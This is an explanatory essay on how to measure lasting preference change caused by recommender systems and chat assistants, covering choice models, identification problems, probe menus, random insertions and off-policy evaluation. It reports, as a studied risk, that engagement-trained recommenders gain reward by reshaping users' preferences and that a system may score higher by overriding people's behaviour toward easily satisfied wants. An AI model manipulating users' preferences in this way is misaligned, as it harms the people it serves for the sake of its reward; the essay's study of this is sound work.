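# Measuring preference change when an AI system has shaped the choices that reveal it

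## What is being measured, and why choices do not show it directly

Recommender systems pick which articles, videos or products a person sees, and chat assistants often suggest what to read, buy or do. Both affect what people choose. Some of that effect passes quickly, as when a reader taps the story at the top of the screen and forgets it. Some of it may last, so that after a year with an app the reader wants different things. This lasting change in what a person wants is called preference change. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all tried to measure it, but nobody can observe a preference directly, so they infer it from people's choices and answers to questions.

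Engineers need the measurement to train systems safely. Software that is rewarded for clicks over a long period can get more reward by making its users easier to please. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing that incentive by scoring each action as if the user's preferences had developed the way they would have under some default action. An action then earns nothing for changing the user. This method requires an estimate of how the preferences would have developed. Preferences can also still change after the incentive is removed. In the paper's simulated recommender, users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and their preferences drifted somewhat even when the software picked articles at random.

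Anyone judging a finished system also needs an estimate of users' preferences, because engagement is a poor substitute. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation in which the users' preferences were known because the researchers had set them. A recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that optimized only for the next choice. Scoring the same items by the users' initial preferences reversed the ranking, with −0.08 for the long-run recommender and 1.99 for the other. A company with real users cannot calculate this second pair of scores without first estimating preferences.

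### Three meanings of "preference"

A latent preference is how much a person wants one thing relative to another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that psychologists use "desire" for an attitude to a single object and "preference" for a comparison between alternatives. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's choices. A stated preference is what the person reports in a rating, survey or instruction.

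Revealed and stated preferences are both faulty evidence of the latent preference. People choose with limited time and knowledge, and they may answer questions dishonestly or be swayed by the wording. The two kinds of evidence also disagree with each other. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of records from a working news app. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked most was among the interests they had declared, compared with 62% when the declared interests were shuffled among users. Park also compared each user's declared categories with the three they clicked most. The number of categories in both sets, divided by the number in either set, averaged 0.23.

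### From a preference to a choice

Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so two people with opposite preferences can make the same choice. *Preferences* (Guala, 2019) gives the example of two diners. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but goes to Bella Napoli because he thinks Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. An observer would have to know what each man believes to infer their preferences from their choices.

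Beliefs, meaning what a person expects an option to be like or to lead to, are one of several things that stand between a preference and a choice. Another is the menu, the set of options the system puts in front of the person at one moment. A third is the frame: features of presentation, such as order or a default setting, that can alter a choice without altering what the options are worth to the person. Then there is chance, since people do not choose the same way every time. A choice model is an assumed rule that turns all of this into probabilities. A common form is:

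P(x | M, f, b, u) = exp(β[u·b(x) + f(x)]) ÷ Σ exp(β[u·b(y) + f(y)]), with the sum taken over every option y in M

Here M is the menu and x is one option on it. b(x) lists the qualities the person expects x to have, and u lists how much the person cares about each one. u·b(x) multiplies these pair by pair and adds the results, giving what x is worth to that person. f(x) is the push that x gets from its presentation. β sets how much chance affects the choice. At zero the person picks at random, and at a high value the person nearly always takes the option with the highest total. If the person overlooks some of the menu, the sum should run only over the consideration set, the options the person actually weighs.

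Carroll and colleagues assumed a simpler rule of this type, which has no frame term and weights each item by how common it is on the menu. Beliefs also work differently in their simulation, where what users expect the app to offer next affects what they come to want.

With two options, the formula can be written more simply using the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other. The log-odds equal β times the gap in worth plus the gap in push. Suppose a news app repeatedly offers a user one politics story and one sports story. The user picks politics 50% of the time at the start of the year and 73% at the end, so the log-odds of picking politics rise from 0 to about 1. The user may have come to care more about politics, or the app may have moved politics to the top of the screen, started offering duller sports stories, or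 convinced the user that its political reporting is accurate. Any of these could produce the same rise, and we cannot tell from the clicks alone which one did.

An AI system can act on every part of the formula.

| Part of the choice | Recommender | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Selects ten stories out of thousands | Names three laptops when the user asks which to buy |
| Frame | Sets the order, the picture size and what plays next | Lists one laptop first and describes it as the sensible pick |
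| Beliefs | Shows headlines and previews that tell the user what to expect | Supplies claims about battery life, true or false |
| Preference | May change what the user cares about through months of exposure | May change how much weight the user gives to price against durability |
| Chance | Encourages quick, careless taps with an endless feed | Can make choices more or less careful, depending on how it asks |

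The menu is harder to know than the table suggests. In Park's audit, only 11% of the clicks that could be compared with a recommendation list from the same day were on articles in that list. About 65% of the clicks Park could match to an article came through headline modules elsewhere in the app. The recommender's list may therefore be a small part of what the user was choosing from. Chance also matters, because its role can vary with preferences. Carroll and colleagues let β depend on what their simulated users liked, so that people with certain tastes chose more predictably. A recommender could then raise engagement by moving people toward those tastes.

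Influence also carries over from one choice to the next. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) models a person's preferences and beliefs at each step as depending on what the AI did at the previous step and on how it presented information. The model separates these two influences because training determines what the AI does, while designers and institutions control how information is presented. The system cannot observe the person's preferences or beliefs directly, so it has to infer them from behaviour, feedback and language. A story at the top of the screen can therefore get a click today because of its placement, and also change the preference behind next month's click.

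### The quantity to estimate

The target is a difference:

effect of the system = preference under the system − preference under the baseline

The baseline is how the person's preferences would have developed without the system's influence, or with a stated substitute in place of the system. Carroll and colleagues, for instance, used a recommender that picks at random. The measured effect depends on the substitute, so a number means little without a stated baseline.

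Suppose, in the invented example, that the whole move from 50% to 73% was a real change in preference, but that it was an election year and the user would have reached 60% without the app. A 60% chance corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4, so the app's effect is about 0.6, although the user's preference changed by 1. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the election's effect of about 0.4 to the app.

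Both preferences in that subtraction are unknown. The user's choices depend on the menu, the frame, the user's beliefs and chance as well as on the preference the user has now, but a researcher can learn more about that preference by offering more choices and asking more questions. More questions to this user can't measure the preference the user would have had, because the year that would have produced it did not happen. That estimate has to come from other people or from a model. An error in either preference changes the estimated effect by the same amount. For example, if better measurement lowered the user's present preference by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8, the estimated effect would drop by a third, from 0.6 to 0.4.

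The subtraction also does not show whether a measured change of 0.6 toward politics was good or bad for the user. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* distinguishes the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions from the person's actual interests. It lists five conditions under which the two tend to differ, including passive choice, limited personal experience and third-party marketing. All three are common on a feed.

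### Is there anything there to measure?

Many psychologists doubt that the user already has a preference for the app to change, though the discussion so far has spoken as if this were so for convenience. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, thinks the evidence favours the view that people often form a preference at the moment someone asks for it, based on whatever the question makes prominent.

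Slovic's best evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered players in a Las Vegas casino two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But of the players who chose the safer bet, 87% then asked a higher price to sell the riskier one, so their choices and their prices implied opposite preferences. Economists who suspected a flaw in the experiments added incentives and controls, and the reversals persisted. Later work traced most reversals to the high prices people put on the risky bet, but Slovic does not conclude that choosing shows the true preference and pricing distorts it. In a book they edited, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic conclude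 more generally that people may build preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How Actions Create – Not Just Reveal – Preferences*, add that the constructed preference can last. In one experiment they review, people said whether they would buy various products at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number, and then bid in an auction. Those with higher numbers bid more for wine. Although the starting point was arbitrary, their later bids were consistent, with higher offers for better bottles. Ariely and Norton call this self-herding. People look at what they did before, infer that they must have liked it, and do it again.

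This is a problem for anyone measuring an app's influence. A user may tap a story just because it is well placed, and that tap helps create the taste that later taps seem to confirm. Consistent choices therefore do not prove that the user already had the preference. Asking users what they prefer does not avoid the problem because, as Kanwal and Tran put it, elicitation is itself an intervention. If the strongest form of the objection is right, the subtraction above cannot be done, because there is nothing to subtract.

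### Preferences as dispositions

I do not think the strongest form follows from the evidence.

 

Guala argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that a choice is evidence of the disposition, not the disposition itself. Solubility is also a disposition, since dry sugar is soluble because it would dissolve in water. The mental processes behind a preference can vary. On this account, the invented user's preference for politics over sport is the log-odds that the user would pick politics under standard conditions. Those conditions would include a fixed layout, the same information for everyone, and a probe menu, which is a standard set of options that everyone sees and that the researcher chose without regard to the app's predictions. The user may well construct each choice on the spot, but if they do so in much the same way each time, there is a stable quantity to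 estimate. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) likewise argues that stable preferences are compatible with theories of construction.

There is some evidence that people do settle down in this way. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, had 84 students evaluate unpleasant noises, for which people have no firm tastes to begin with. The noises differed in loudness, length and the points they earned, which counted toward the students' pay. At first, some students only read descriptions of the noises, some also heard them, some chose between pairs with an obvious winner, and some chose between pairs that involved real trade-offs. All of them then compared new noises in 45 pairings. Preferences stabilised fastest among the students who had faced trade-offs, and two further studies found that making choices, and repeating them, also increased stability.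 Slovic himself reports that preference reversals eventually vanished in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

A reader's taste becomes steadier with practice in choosing, and on a news app that practice comes largely from the app's own menus. The app may therefore have created a reader's stable preference. Stability is still worth measuring, but it cannot replace the baseline.

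Accepting this reply means giving up the idea of a single true preference that any sound method would find. The casino players may have had one stable disposition when choosing and the opposite one when pricing, so a researcher has to say which one they are measuring. It also means giving up on measuring deeper preferences. Carroll and colleagues concede that their notion of preferences accounts only for behaviour in the moment, captures long-term preferences badly, and assumes that fixed preferences exist. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants from practical goals, identity commitments and abstract values. For example, a reader can reliably pick politics from a probe menu and still wish to read less of it.

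If the probe menu nudges everyone toward politics by the same amount, whether or not they used the app, the nudge cancels when one group's result is subtracted from the other's, so the comparison still holds. The nudge does not cancel if a year with the app has changed how people respond to the test, for example by teaching them to tap whatever comes first. This causes differential error, measurement error whose average differs between people exposed to the system and people who were not, and it can look exactly like a change in preference.

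## What interaction logs cannot settle

An interaction log is a company's record of what its users did. For a news app, each line might give a user, a time and the story the user opened. For the invented user, the log would show politics rising from 50% of clicks in January to 73% in December, an increase of 1.0 in log-odds. The company wants to know how much of that rise comes from a change in what the user wants.

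The choice formula in the previous section is a version of the logit model, which economists use to study choices among a limited set of options. At every choice, the model adds a random amount to each option's value to the person, who takes the option with the highest total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities take the exponential form given earlier.

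Heiss points out two limits of such models in a *Stata Journal* article. Adding the same amount to the worth of every option changes no probability, so an analyst can learn from clicks how much more the user likes politics than sport, but not how much the user likes either. Multiplying all the totals by the same factor also changes no probability, so the analyst cannot tell a strong preference from consistent choosing. Someone who picked politics 60% of the time could reach 73% with no change in preference if β, which sets how much chance matters, rose about two and a half times. The invented user started at exactly 50%, which rules out that explanation, and the calculations below keep β at 1.

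### Four explanations for one rise

Suppose the menu holds several stories of each kind. Each story has its own chance of getting the click, so doubling the number of politics stories doubles the odds of a politics click. The log-odds then have four parts:

log-odds of a politics click = preference gap + expected quality gap + position gap + ln(politics stories ÷ sports stories)

Each gap is the figure for politics minus the figure for sport. In January all four parts were zero. In December they must add up to 1.0, and any one of them could account for the whole amount.

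| What changed during the year | Politics share in December | Share if the app went back to January's menu and layout |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preference for politics over sport rose by 1.0 | 73% | 73% |
| The menu now has 2.7 politics stories for every sports story (ln 2.7 = 1.0) | 73% | 50% |
| The user expects politics stories to be better than before, by 1.0 | 73% | 73%, until the user's expectations change |
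| Politics stories moved to a more prominent position, worth 1.0 | 73% | 50% |

Only the top row describes a change in preference. Mixtures of the four causes fit the logs just as well. Each cause could have contributed 0.25, or the user's preference for politics could have fallen by 0.5 while the other three causes added 1.5.

Different explanations here predict exactly the same data, a situation called observational equivalence. More clicks from December would measure the politics share more precisely, to within about three percentage points with 1,000 clicks and a tenth of a point with a million, but they would not show how to divide the 1.0 among the four causes. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even unlimited data of this kind would not determine the quantity the analyst wants.

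The explanations predict different outcomes, as the right-hand column shows. If a company assumes that a user's preferences have changed when the system has only offered more political content, it will keep showing that content to someone who never came to want more of it.

A more detailed log would help with some of this. If it recorded every menu, the analyst could count the politics stories offered and subtract the menu's effect, provided the user looked at the whole menu. Recording positions would help less. The analyst would learn that politics moved to the top in June, but not how much the move increased clicks, since the user's taste may have been changing in the same months. The log would still not record the user's expectations. The timing of the rise is also weak evidence. A sudden jump would suggest a redesign, but a gradual rise could come either from a growing taste or from a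 recommender that adds a few politics stories after every politics click.

Park's audit of a working news app illustrates the difficulty. The largest category in the logged recommendation lists accounted for 37% of the items, while the largest category among the clicks accounted for 69%. These figures don't establish that readers' tastes were much narrower than the recommendations, because most clicks came through headline modules and Park had no full record of what those modules displayed. The headlines may have been less varied than the recommendation lists.

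### Why the order of the clicks may not help

The full sequence of clicks in a log contains more information than a percentage, including how the user reacted after trying something new. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Observation to Intervention* that even this sequence does not expose one kind of user whose impressions are wrong.

The simulated users face a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each of several options has a fixed but unknown chance of turning out well. A user starts with a range of guesses about each option's chance and narrows that range with experience. To choose, the user draws one guess at random from the current range for each option and takes the option with the highest draw. This rule, called Thompson sampling, makes the user explore more at first and less later. An observer sees which options the user picks, but not how they turned out or what the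 user made of them.

A biased user sometimes misperceives how an option turned out. If the bias is fixed, a good outcome seems good with probability u and a bad outcome seems good with probability v, whatever the user believed beforehand. An option that really turns out well with probability μ then seems to turn out well with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

An unbiased user whose options actually turn out well with probability ν would produce every sequence of choices with the same probability as this user, however long the observer watches. Both start with the same guesses, so they have the same chance of picking each option in the first round. Whichever option they pick, they have the same chance of a good impression and revise their guesses in the same way, so their chances match again in the second round. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

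In one of the paper's simulations, u was 0.75 and v was 0.15. The four options had true chances of turning out well of 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35, which seemed to the biased user to be 0.27, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36. For the best option, the sum is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.51. This user still ranks the options correctly, but a fixed bias can also reverse the ranking. In another simulation, u was 0.30 and v was 0.80, so an option that turns out well 60% of the time seems to do so 50% of the time, and one that turns out well 20% of the time seems to do so 70% of the time. The user will tend to settle on the worse option, and an observer who assumes the user is unbiased will conclude that it suits the user best.

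No test that uses only the choices can do better than chance at telling such a pair of users apart. Biechy and colleagues tried several classifiers on 10,000 simulated sequences of each type, up to 800 rounds long, and accuracy stayed at 50%. An observer who also saw the true outcomes could tell the two apart.

On the news app, the pair might be one reader who finds most politics stories disappointing but remembers many of them as good, and another who enjoys them. Pooling many readers might help if they all had the same options and the analyst could determine how good those options were. Biechy and colleagues suggest this as future work but note that if the options can differ between users without limit, a population of biased users can look exactly like a population of unbiased ones.

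### What an observer can learn by intervening

Biechy and colleagues also studied confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In their version, a good outcome always seems good, but a bad outcome is less likely to seem bad the more highly the user already rates the option. This bias can keep a user stuck on a worse option. In a simulation where the best option turned out well 80% of the time, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users got stuck on one that turned out well only 50% of the time.

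An observer can expose this bias by making one option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user learns from the failures and switches to another option, while a user with confirmation bias who already thinks highly of the option sees most of the failures as successes and stays with it. Biechy and colleagues proved that a finite number of forced failures is enough for the user's next choice to reveal which type they are, with an error rate below a limit the observer sets. The proof requires the user to be confident in the option at first, and a lower limit requires more confidence.

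The formula guaranteed 95% accuracy after 260 rounds, but in simulation the observer needed only 16 when the observer could dictate which option the user tried. When the observer had to wait for the user to pick the option, it took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user then had about 10 forced failures instead of 16.

The same test can be useless for detecting a fixed bias. If v is zero, the biased user never mistakes a bad outcome for a good one, so biased and unbiased users both recognize a forced failure and lower their opinion of the option by the same amount. The observer still can't tell them apart. If v is above zero, the biased user mistakes some forced failures for successes, so the two users respond differently, but the paper does not establish how many failures the observer would need to distinguish them.

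It also remains open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching. Biechy and colleagues proved that watching fails for a fixed bias and that intervening works for confirmation bias, but they did not prove that confirmation bias is undetectable in logs.

A company could not run this test on its readers either, because they would probably give up on an app that served them 16 bad stories in a row. Biechy and colleagues make the same point, and also think nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users. The test would also change what it measures, since an unbiased reader would think less of politics stories afterward.

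### What people want and how they choose

Biechy and colleagues assume that the observer knows how users choose, apart from one possible bias. Nobody knows the rule that turns real people's wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without assuming such a rule. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, which is a large advantage.

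Even this rules out no reward function. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the behaviour, because a planner may produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with both explanations, although she wants to win in the first and lose in the second.

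When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They argue that some very short programs give absurd answers. A program that generates the person's behaviour needs only a little extra code to describe a planner that ignores rewards and a reward function that is zero everywhere. With a different small addition, it describes a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward and a reward function that gives one point for doing whatever the person does.

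For every sensible account of a person, there is another of almost the same length that predicts the same choices. It reverses the reward function and adds a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. On the news app, this second account describes a user who hates politics stories and reliably picks what they hate.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account must be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which behaviours are biases and how large each bias is. They present this as a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their case. The shortest program that generates someone's behaviour might compute it from what the person really wants, in which case programs that ignore those wants would be slightly longer. Length would still not rule out the mirror-image account, because its two minus signs add almost nothing to the program.

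Two accounts of a user's preferences can always make the same predictions and still call for different actions. If the user loves politics stories, the app should show more of them, and if the user hates them, it should stop. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that draws on the paper, observes that physics theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, but treats preferences as a different case.

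### How much a few assumptions restore

Nobody seriously thinks that the user hates politics and seeks it out. People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, which they call normative. The natural reply to their result is that an analyst may need only a few such assumptions.

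Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this reply in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that the analyst knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. Their simulated agents moved around small grids towards rewarding squares. Some agents were optimal, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged how reliably their moves would work. A neural network had to learn both how the agents planned and which rewards they sought. Shah and colleagues then measured what share of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

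The network averaged 86% when it began as a near-optimal planner, and 90% when it could first train on tasks with known rewards. With neither, it averaged about 3%. Assuming that every agent is perfectly rational gave 67%, and adding logit-style noise to that assumption gave 80%. A little knowledge about people therefore improves the results a lot, at least in a simulation where the assumptions are roughly true.

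Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an observer who treats a systematically biased person as merely noisy can do worse than one who ignores the person's behaviour and keeps their initial guess. An observer with a correct model of the bias, however, can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. If the analyst assumes only that the average amount by which the person's choices fall short of their favourite option shrinks towards zero, the choices reveal the favourite and nothing about the rest. Someone who ends up watching only thrillers might find comedies almost as good or unbearable. If the person instead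 learns their tastes but keeps choosing by a logit rule, they will still pick a comedy now and then, and how often they do shows how much less they like it. An analyst who knows β can then recover the strength of every preference, apart from a constant added to all of them.

These results all concern a person whom the analyst only observes. On the news app, the system under study also chooses the options, and the assumptions then rule out much less. For example, the assumption that people are close to optimal rules out a user who hates politics but seeks it out. It gives no reason to favour any of the four rows of the table above over the others, because in each row the user chooses sensibly, given what the app offers and what the user expects.

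The method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues has the same problem. With two options, it divides the log-odds of the observed choices by β, which gives a preference of 1.0 for the invented user in December whichever row is true. Their guarantee assumes that the person learns from true rewards, but an app can use misleading previews to keep a reader's expectations wrong. The guarantee also weakens as the least-chosen option becomes rarer, so an app that stops offering sport removes the evidence about how much the user likes it.

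The most troublesome assumption is that people plan in the same way throughout, which Shah and colleagues themselves call very strong. If politics stories held the top position all year while the user learned from the app to tap whatever came first, an analyst who assumes an unchanging way of choosing will attribute the whole rise in politics taps to preference, without testing whether the new habit caused it.

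In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they like the products. The people may now want something new and pursue it rationally, or they may want what they always wanted while the system overrides their behaviour. Both explanations fit everything the people do. Armstrong and Mindermann propose to detect overriding by checking whether the new behaviour serves the original preferences badly, but this requires the analyst to know what those preferences were and that they have not changed. They add that a system uncertain between the two explanations may have a higher expected score if it overrides people's behaviour, because it can steer them towards a want that is easy to satisfy.

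The reply is therefore a reason to reject the absurd explanations but not the ordinary ones. Carroll and colleagues fit a model of the user to the log, which requires assumptions of the same sort. To tell the ordinary explanations apart, an analyst needs choices from menus that the system did not build around its own predictions, such as randomised menus.

### What a log has to record

Companies often discard the information that such an analysis needs, and nobody can reconstruct it later. Park could match 17,232 clicks to articles, but a third of them had no recommendation list from the same day. The other lists recorded which articles the recommender had made available, but not whether they appeared on screen or whether the user clicked before or after the app generated the list. The app also kept only the latest version of each user's profile, so Park could not tell what interests a user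 had declared at the time of a given click.

Before analysis starts, the log should contain four things for every choice:

- The whole menu, including the items the user ignored. It should cover headline modules, search results and notifications as well as the recommendation list, with times that show what appeared before the click.
- The position of each item, along with its size, its picture, any default or autoplay setting, and the version of the layout.
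- The explanations the user saw, word for word. These include headlines, previews, labels such as "because you read about the election", and anything a chat assistant said about the options. They are the best available evidence of what the user expected.
- The rule that selected and ordered the items, including the software version, the information it held about the user at that moment, and the probability it gave to showing each item. If the rule put politics first only for people it expected to click on politics, position and preference will rise together, and the analyst needs to know where the rule left something to chance.

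## Separating changed preferences from changed options

A company that records every menu can compare what a user picked with the alternatives, but this only helps if the menus varied. If the invented user saw mostly politics stories all autumn, even a perfect record contains few menus with a reasonable share of sport. The company has to create some of those menus itself, either by showing everyone the same probe menu from time to time or by putting randomly chosen stories into the ordinary feed.

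Researchers who lack access to a company's app can build their own. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a research video platform that logs every event together with what the user was being shown at the time. It also lets researchers change the home feed without changing the recommendations beside each video, so they can tell which of the two altered people's viewing.

### The same menu for everyone

Suppose that in December the invented app shows its user probe menus, each with one politics story and one sports story drawn at random from the day's news. The layout and previews match the rest of the app, so only the options differ. The user picks politics 62% of the time, compared with 73% on the app's usual menus. That lowers the log-odds from 1.0 to about 0.5, so half of the year's rise came from the options on offer. The other half may be a change in preference, but it also includes anything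 the user has come to expect of politics stories and any advantage the layout gives those stories.

One user's probe results are imprecise. With 100 probe choices, a result of 62% is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 72%, and few readers would tolerate many more probes. A company would usually have to pool results from many users and estimate an average change.

People who have not used the app should see the same probe menus, so that the analyst does not attribute the effect of that week's news to the app.

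On a large platform, it can be hard to find people whom the system has not affected. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a video platform that assigned 10% of users to the treatment group. The recommender learned from all users' viewing together, so changes in treated users' behaviour could also alter what the control group saw. This would make the two groups more alike, so the paper treats its estimates as lower bounds.

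### Random items in an ordinary feed

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the largest public record of random insertions that tracks individual users. It comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. The researchers sampled 7,583 videos after filtering out spam such as advertisements. Each time the app drew up a list of recommendations for a user in the study, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one video on the list, chosen at random, with a random video from the 7,583. It made 1,186,059 of these replacements for 27,285 users between April 22 and May 8, 2022, without the users' knowledge.

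Some earlier datasets of random recommendations were larger but had user identities removed, so researchers couldn't use them to follow one person's preferences over time. Others kept the identities but were very small, including one in which 290 people each rated 16 random items.

*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the Kuaishou data to compare random insertions with ordinary recommendations across the same 12,472 users and the same 5,486 videos. On average, users watched 34% of a video when the recommender had chosen it and 13% when the software had inserted it at random. Because the users and videos were the same, the difference must come from which user saw which video, and in what circumstances.

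The ordinary log therefore greatly exaggerated users' interest in everything, but it kept the types of video in roughly the right order. Seven of the ten most-watched categories were the same in both datasets. This is partly reassuring, because an exaggeration that is equal for politics and sport cancels out when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

The exaggeration was not quite equal across categories, however. After Zhang and colleagues removed the general difference, the category averages were still about 5 percentage points apart. They attributed about half of this gap to the mix of videos within each category. On the news app, a recommender that got better at choosing politics stories could similarly make its users look more interested in politics.

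The data do not show which video each insertion replaced or where on the list it appeared, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 34% and 13% came from good matching rather than position. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a choice model to separate similar effects on Netflix. It compares the chance that a user watches a title recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arose because the users who got the recommendation were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% arose because the recommendation affected them more than it would affect other users. The remaining 7% was the boost that a recommendation would give any title with any user.

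These shares rest on the assumption that, among users who looked alike to the recommender, differences in what it showed were unrelated to taste. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against an experiment that randomly raised or lowered the proportion of recommendations from different categories. The model's predictions of how viewers would move between titles correlated at 0.86 with the experiment's results.

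Seventeen days of insertions are too few to detect a slow change in taste. A news app would have to insert random stories all year and compare how the user responded to them in January and in December. If it inserted them only in January, measured the error in the ordinary log, and applied the same correction all year, the error could change as the recommender learned more about its users, and the analyst would mistake that for a change in the users. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of correction over a short interval. Separate corrections for each category, estimated in late April, reduced the average error in early May to 2.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for a single correction applied to every category.

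Random items also reduce engagement, since people like them less. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that replacing all of Netflix's recommendations with random ones would reduce engagement by 16%. Inserting a random item occasionally would reduce it far less.

### Options the system never showed

An analyst who has no random insertions may try to get the same information by reweighting the log. Suppose the app showed balanced menus on 10% of visits and politics-heavy menus on the other 90%. To estimate what the user would do if half the menus were balanced, the analyst can count each choice from a balanced menu five times, because 50% divided by 10% is 5. In general, each choice gets this weight:

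weight = probability of the menu under the rule of interest ÷ probability of the menu under the rule that produced the log

If the app never showed a balanced menu, the analyst would have to divide by zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three items, which a system can put in six orders. The old system always used one order, which the new system would use only 10% of the time. The logged choices therefore get a weight of 0.1, and the other five orders have no data to weight. The standard method in effect counts those orders as worth nothing, so it leaves out what users would do the other 90% of the time. More data from the old system would only add choices from the same order. Tanaka and colleagues note that large commercial systems often choose what to show without any randomness.

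One method relies on the randomness in users' clicks. Even when the order of items never changes, people sometimes click the second or third item, so the analyst can weight each click by how likely the user would be to click that item under the new order compared with the old one. This requires good estimates of the click probabilities. It also assumes that an item's value to the user after a click does not depend on the other items in the list. The method can help when a system has only rearranged its items. If the system never showed an item, nobody could click on it, and the weight is undefined.

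The Kuaishou data illustrate how much a log can leave out. For the users Zhang and colleagues studied, almost a quarter of the random insertions were videos that the recommender had not shown to any of those users in the same part of the app during the same weeks.

A statistical model can estimate how users would respond to unseen options from how they responded to similar ones, but it too benefits from randomised data. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, had language models predict which of two headlines for the same article had attracted more clicks in randomised tests. A small model was right 54% of the time when simply asked, and the much larger Opus 5.5 was right 72% of the time. After training on clicks from earlier randomised tests, the small model reached 86.5%. The models were predicting the response of a whole audience, which is easier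 than predicting how one reader's taste has changed.

### How options compete

An analyst with a complete record of the menus still has to calculate how much they affected the choices. The previous section did this by assuming that doubling the number of politics stories doubles the odds of a politics click. This assumption comes from the logit model and may be false. For example, someone who wants to read one politics story a day will not read three just because the app offers three.

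Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, show how much can depend on such an assumption. They compare the logit model with the exponomial model, in which weak options lose proportionally more when a new option appears. For two options worth 3 and 1, both models predict that people will choose the better one 88.1% of the time. When a third option worth 2 is added, the weakest option's predicted share is 9.0% under the logit model and 5.3% under the exponomial model. An analyst who saw the 5.3% share and wrongly assumed a logit model would conclude that people liked the option less than they did.

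Krause and Oosterhuis simulated 500 users choosing from menus of four items. They showed 25 items either only beside very popular items or only beside very unpopular ones. The users' preferences were the same in both cases, so a good method should rank the 25 items the same way. When the users followed the exponomial rule, the logit model's ranking of these items shifted by 6.4 places on average, compared with 1.6 for a model that learned the choice rule from the data. When the users followed a logit rule, the logit model's ranking shifted by only 1.3 places.

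By contrast, showing the 25 items almost twice as often moved them by less than one place under every model. An analyst who corrects for how often politics appeared should therefore also check what appeared next to it. If the app paired politics with duller sports stories as the year went on, an analyst using the wrong choice rule could mistake some of the effect for a change in taste.

The results come from synthetic data in which the analyst knew every menu exactly. Even the model that learns the choice rule assumes that the random parts of different items' appeal are independent, which is doubtful when two politics stories cover the same speech. A probe menu avoids most of this calculation by giving users the same options in January and December, or with and without the app, so the analyst does not have to work out how a different menu would have changed their choices.

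### When a language model writes the options

Developers of chat assistants often learn what people want by having them compare two answers to the same question. The system under study usually writes both answers, so it also determines the options. If its complete answers are nearly always long, an analyst cannot tell from people's choices whether they value completeness or length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this as the same missing-coverage problem that arises with other logged data. The analyst needs examples of every combination of the qualities that matter to people, but not of every possible text.

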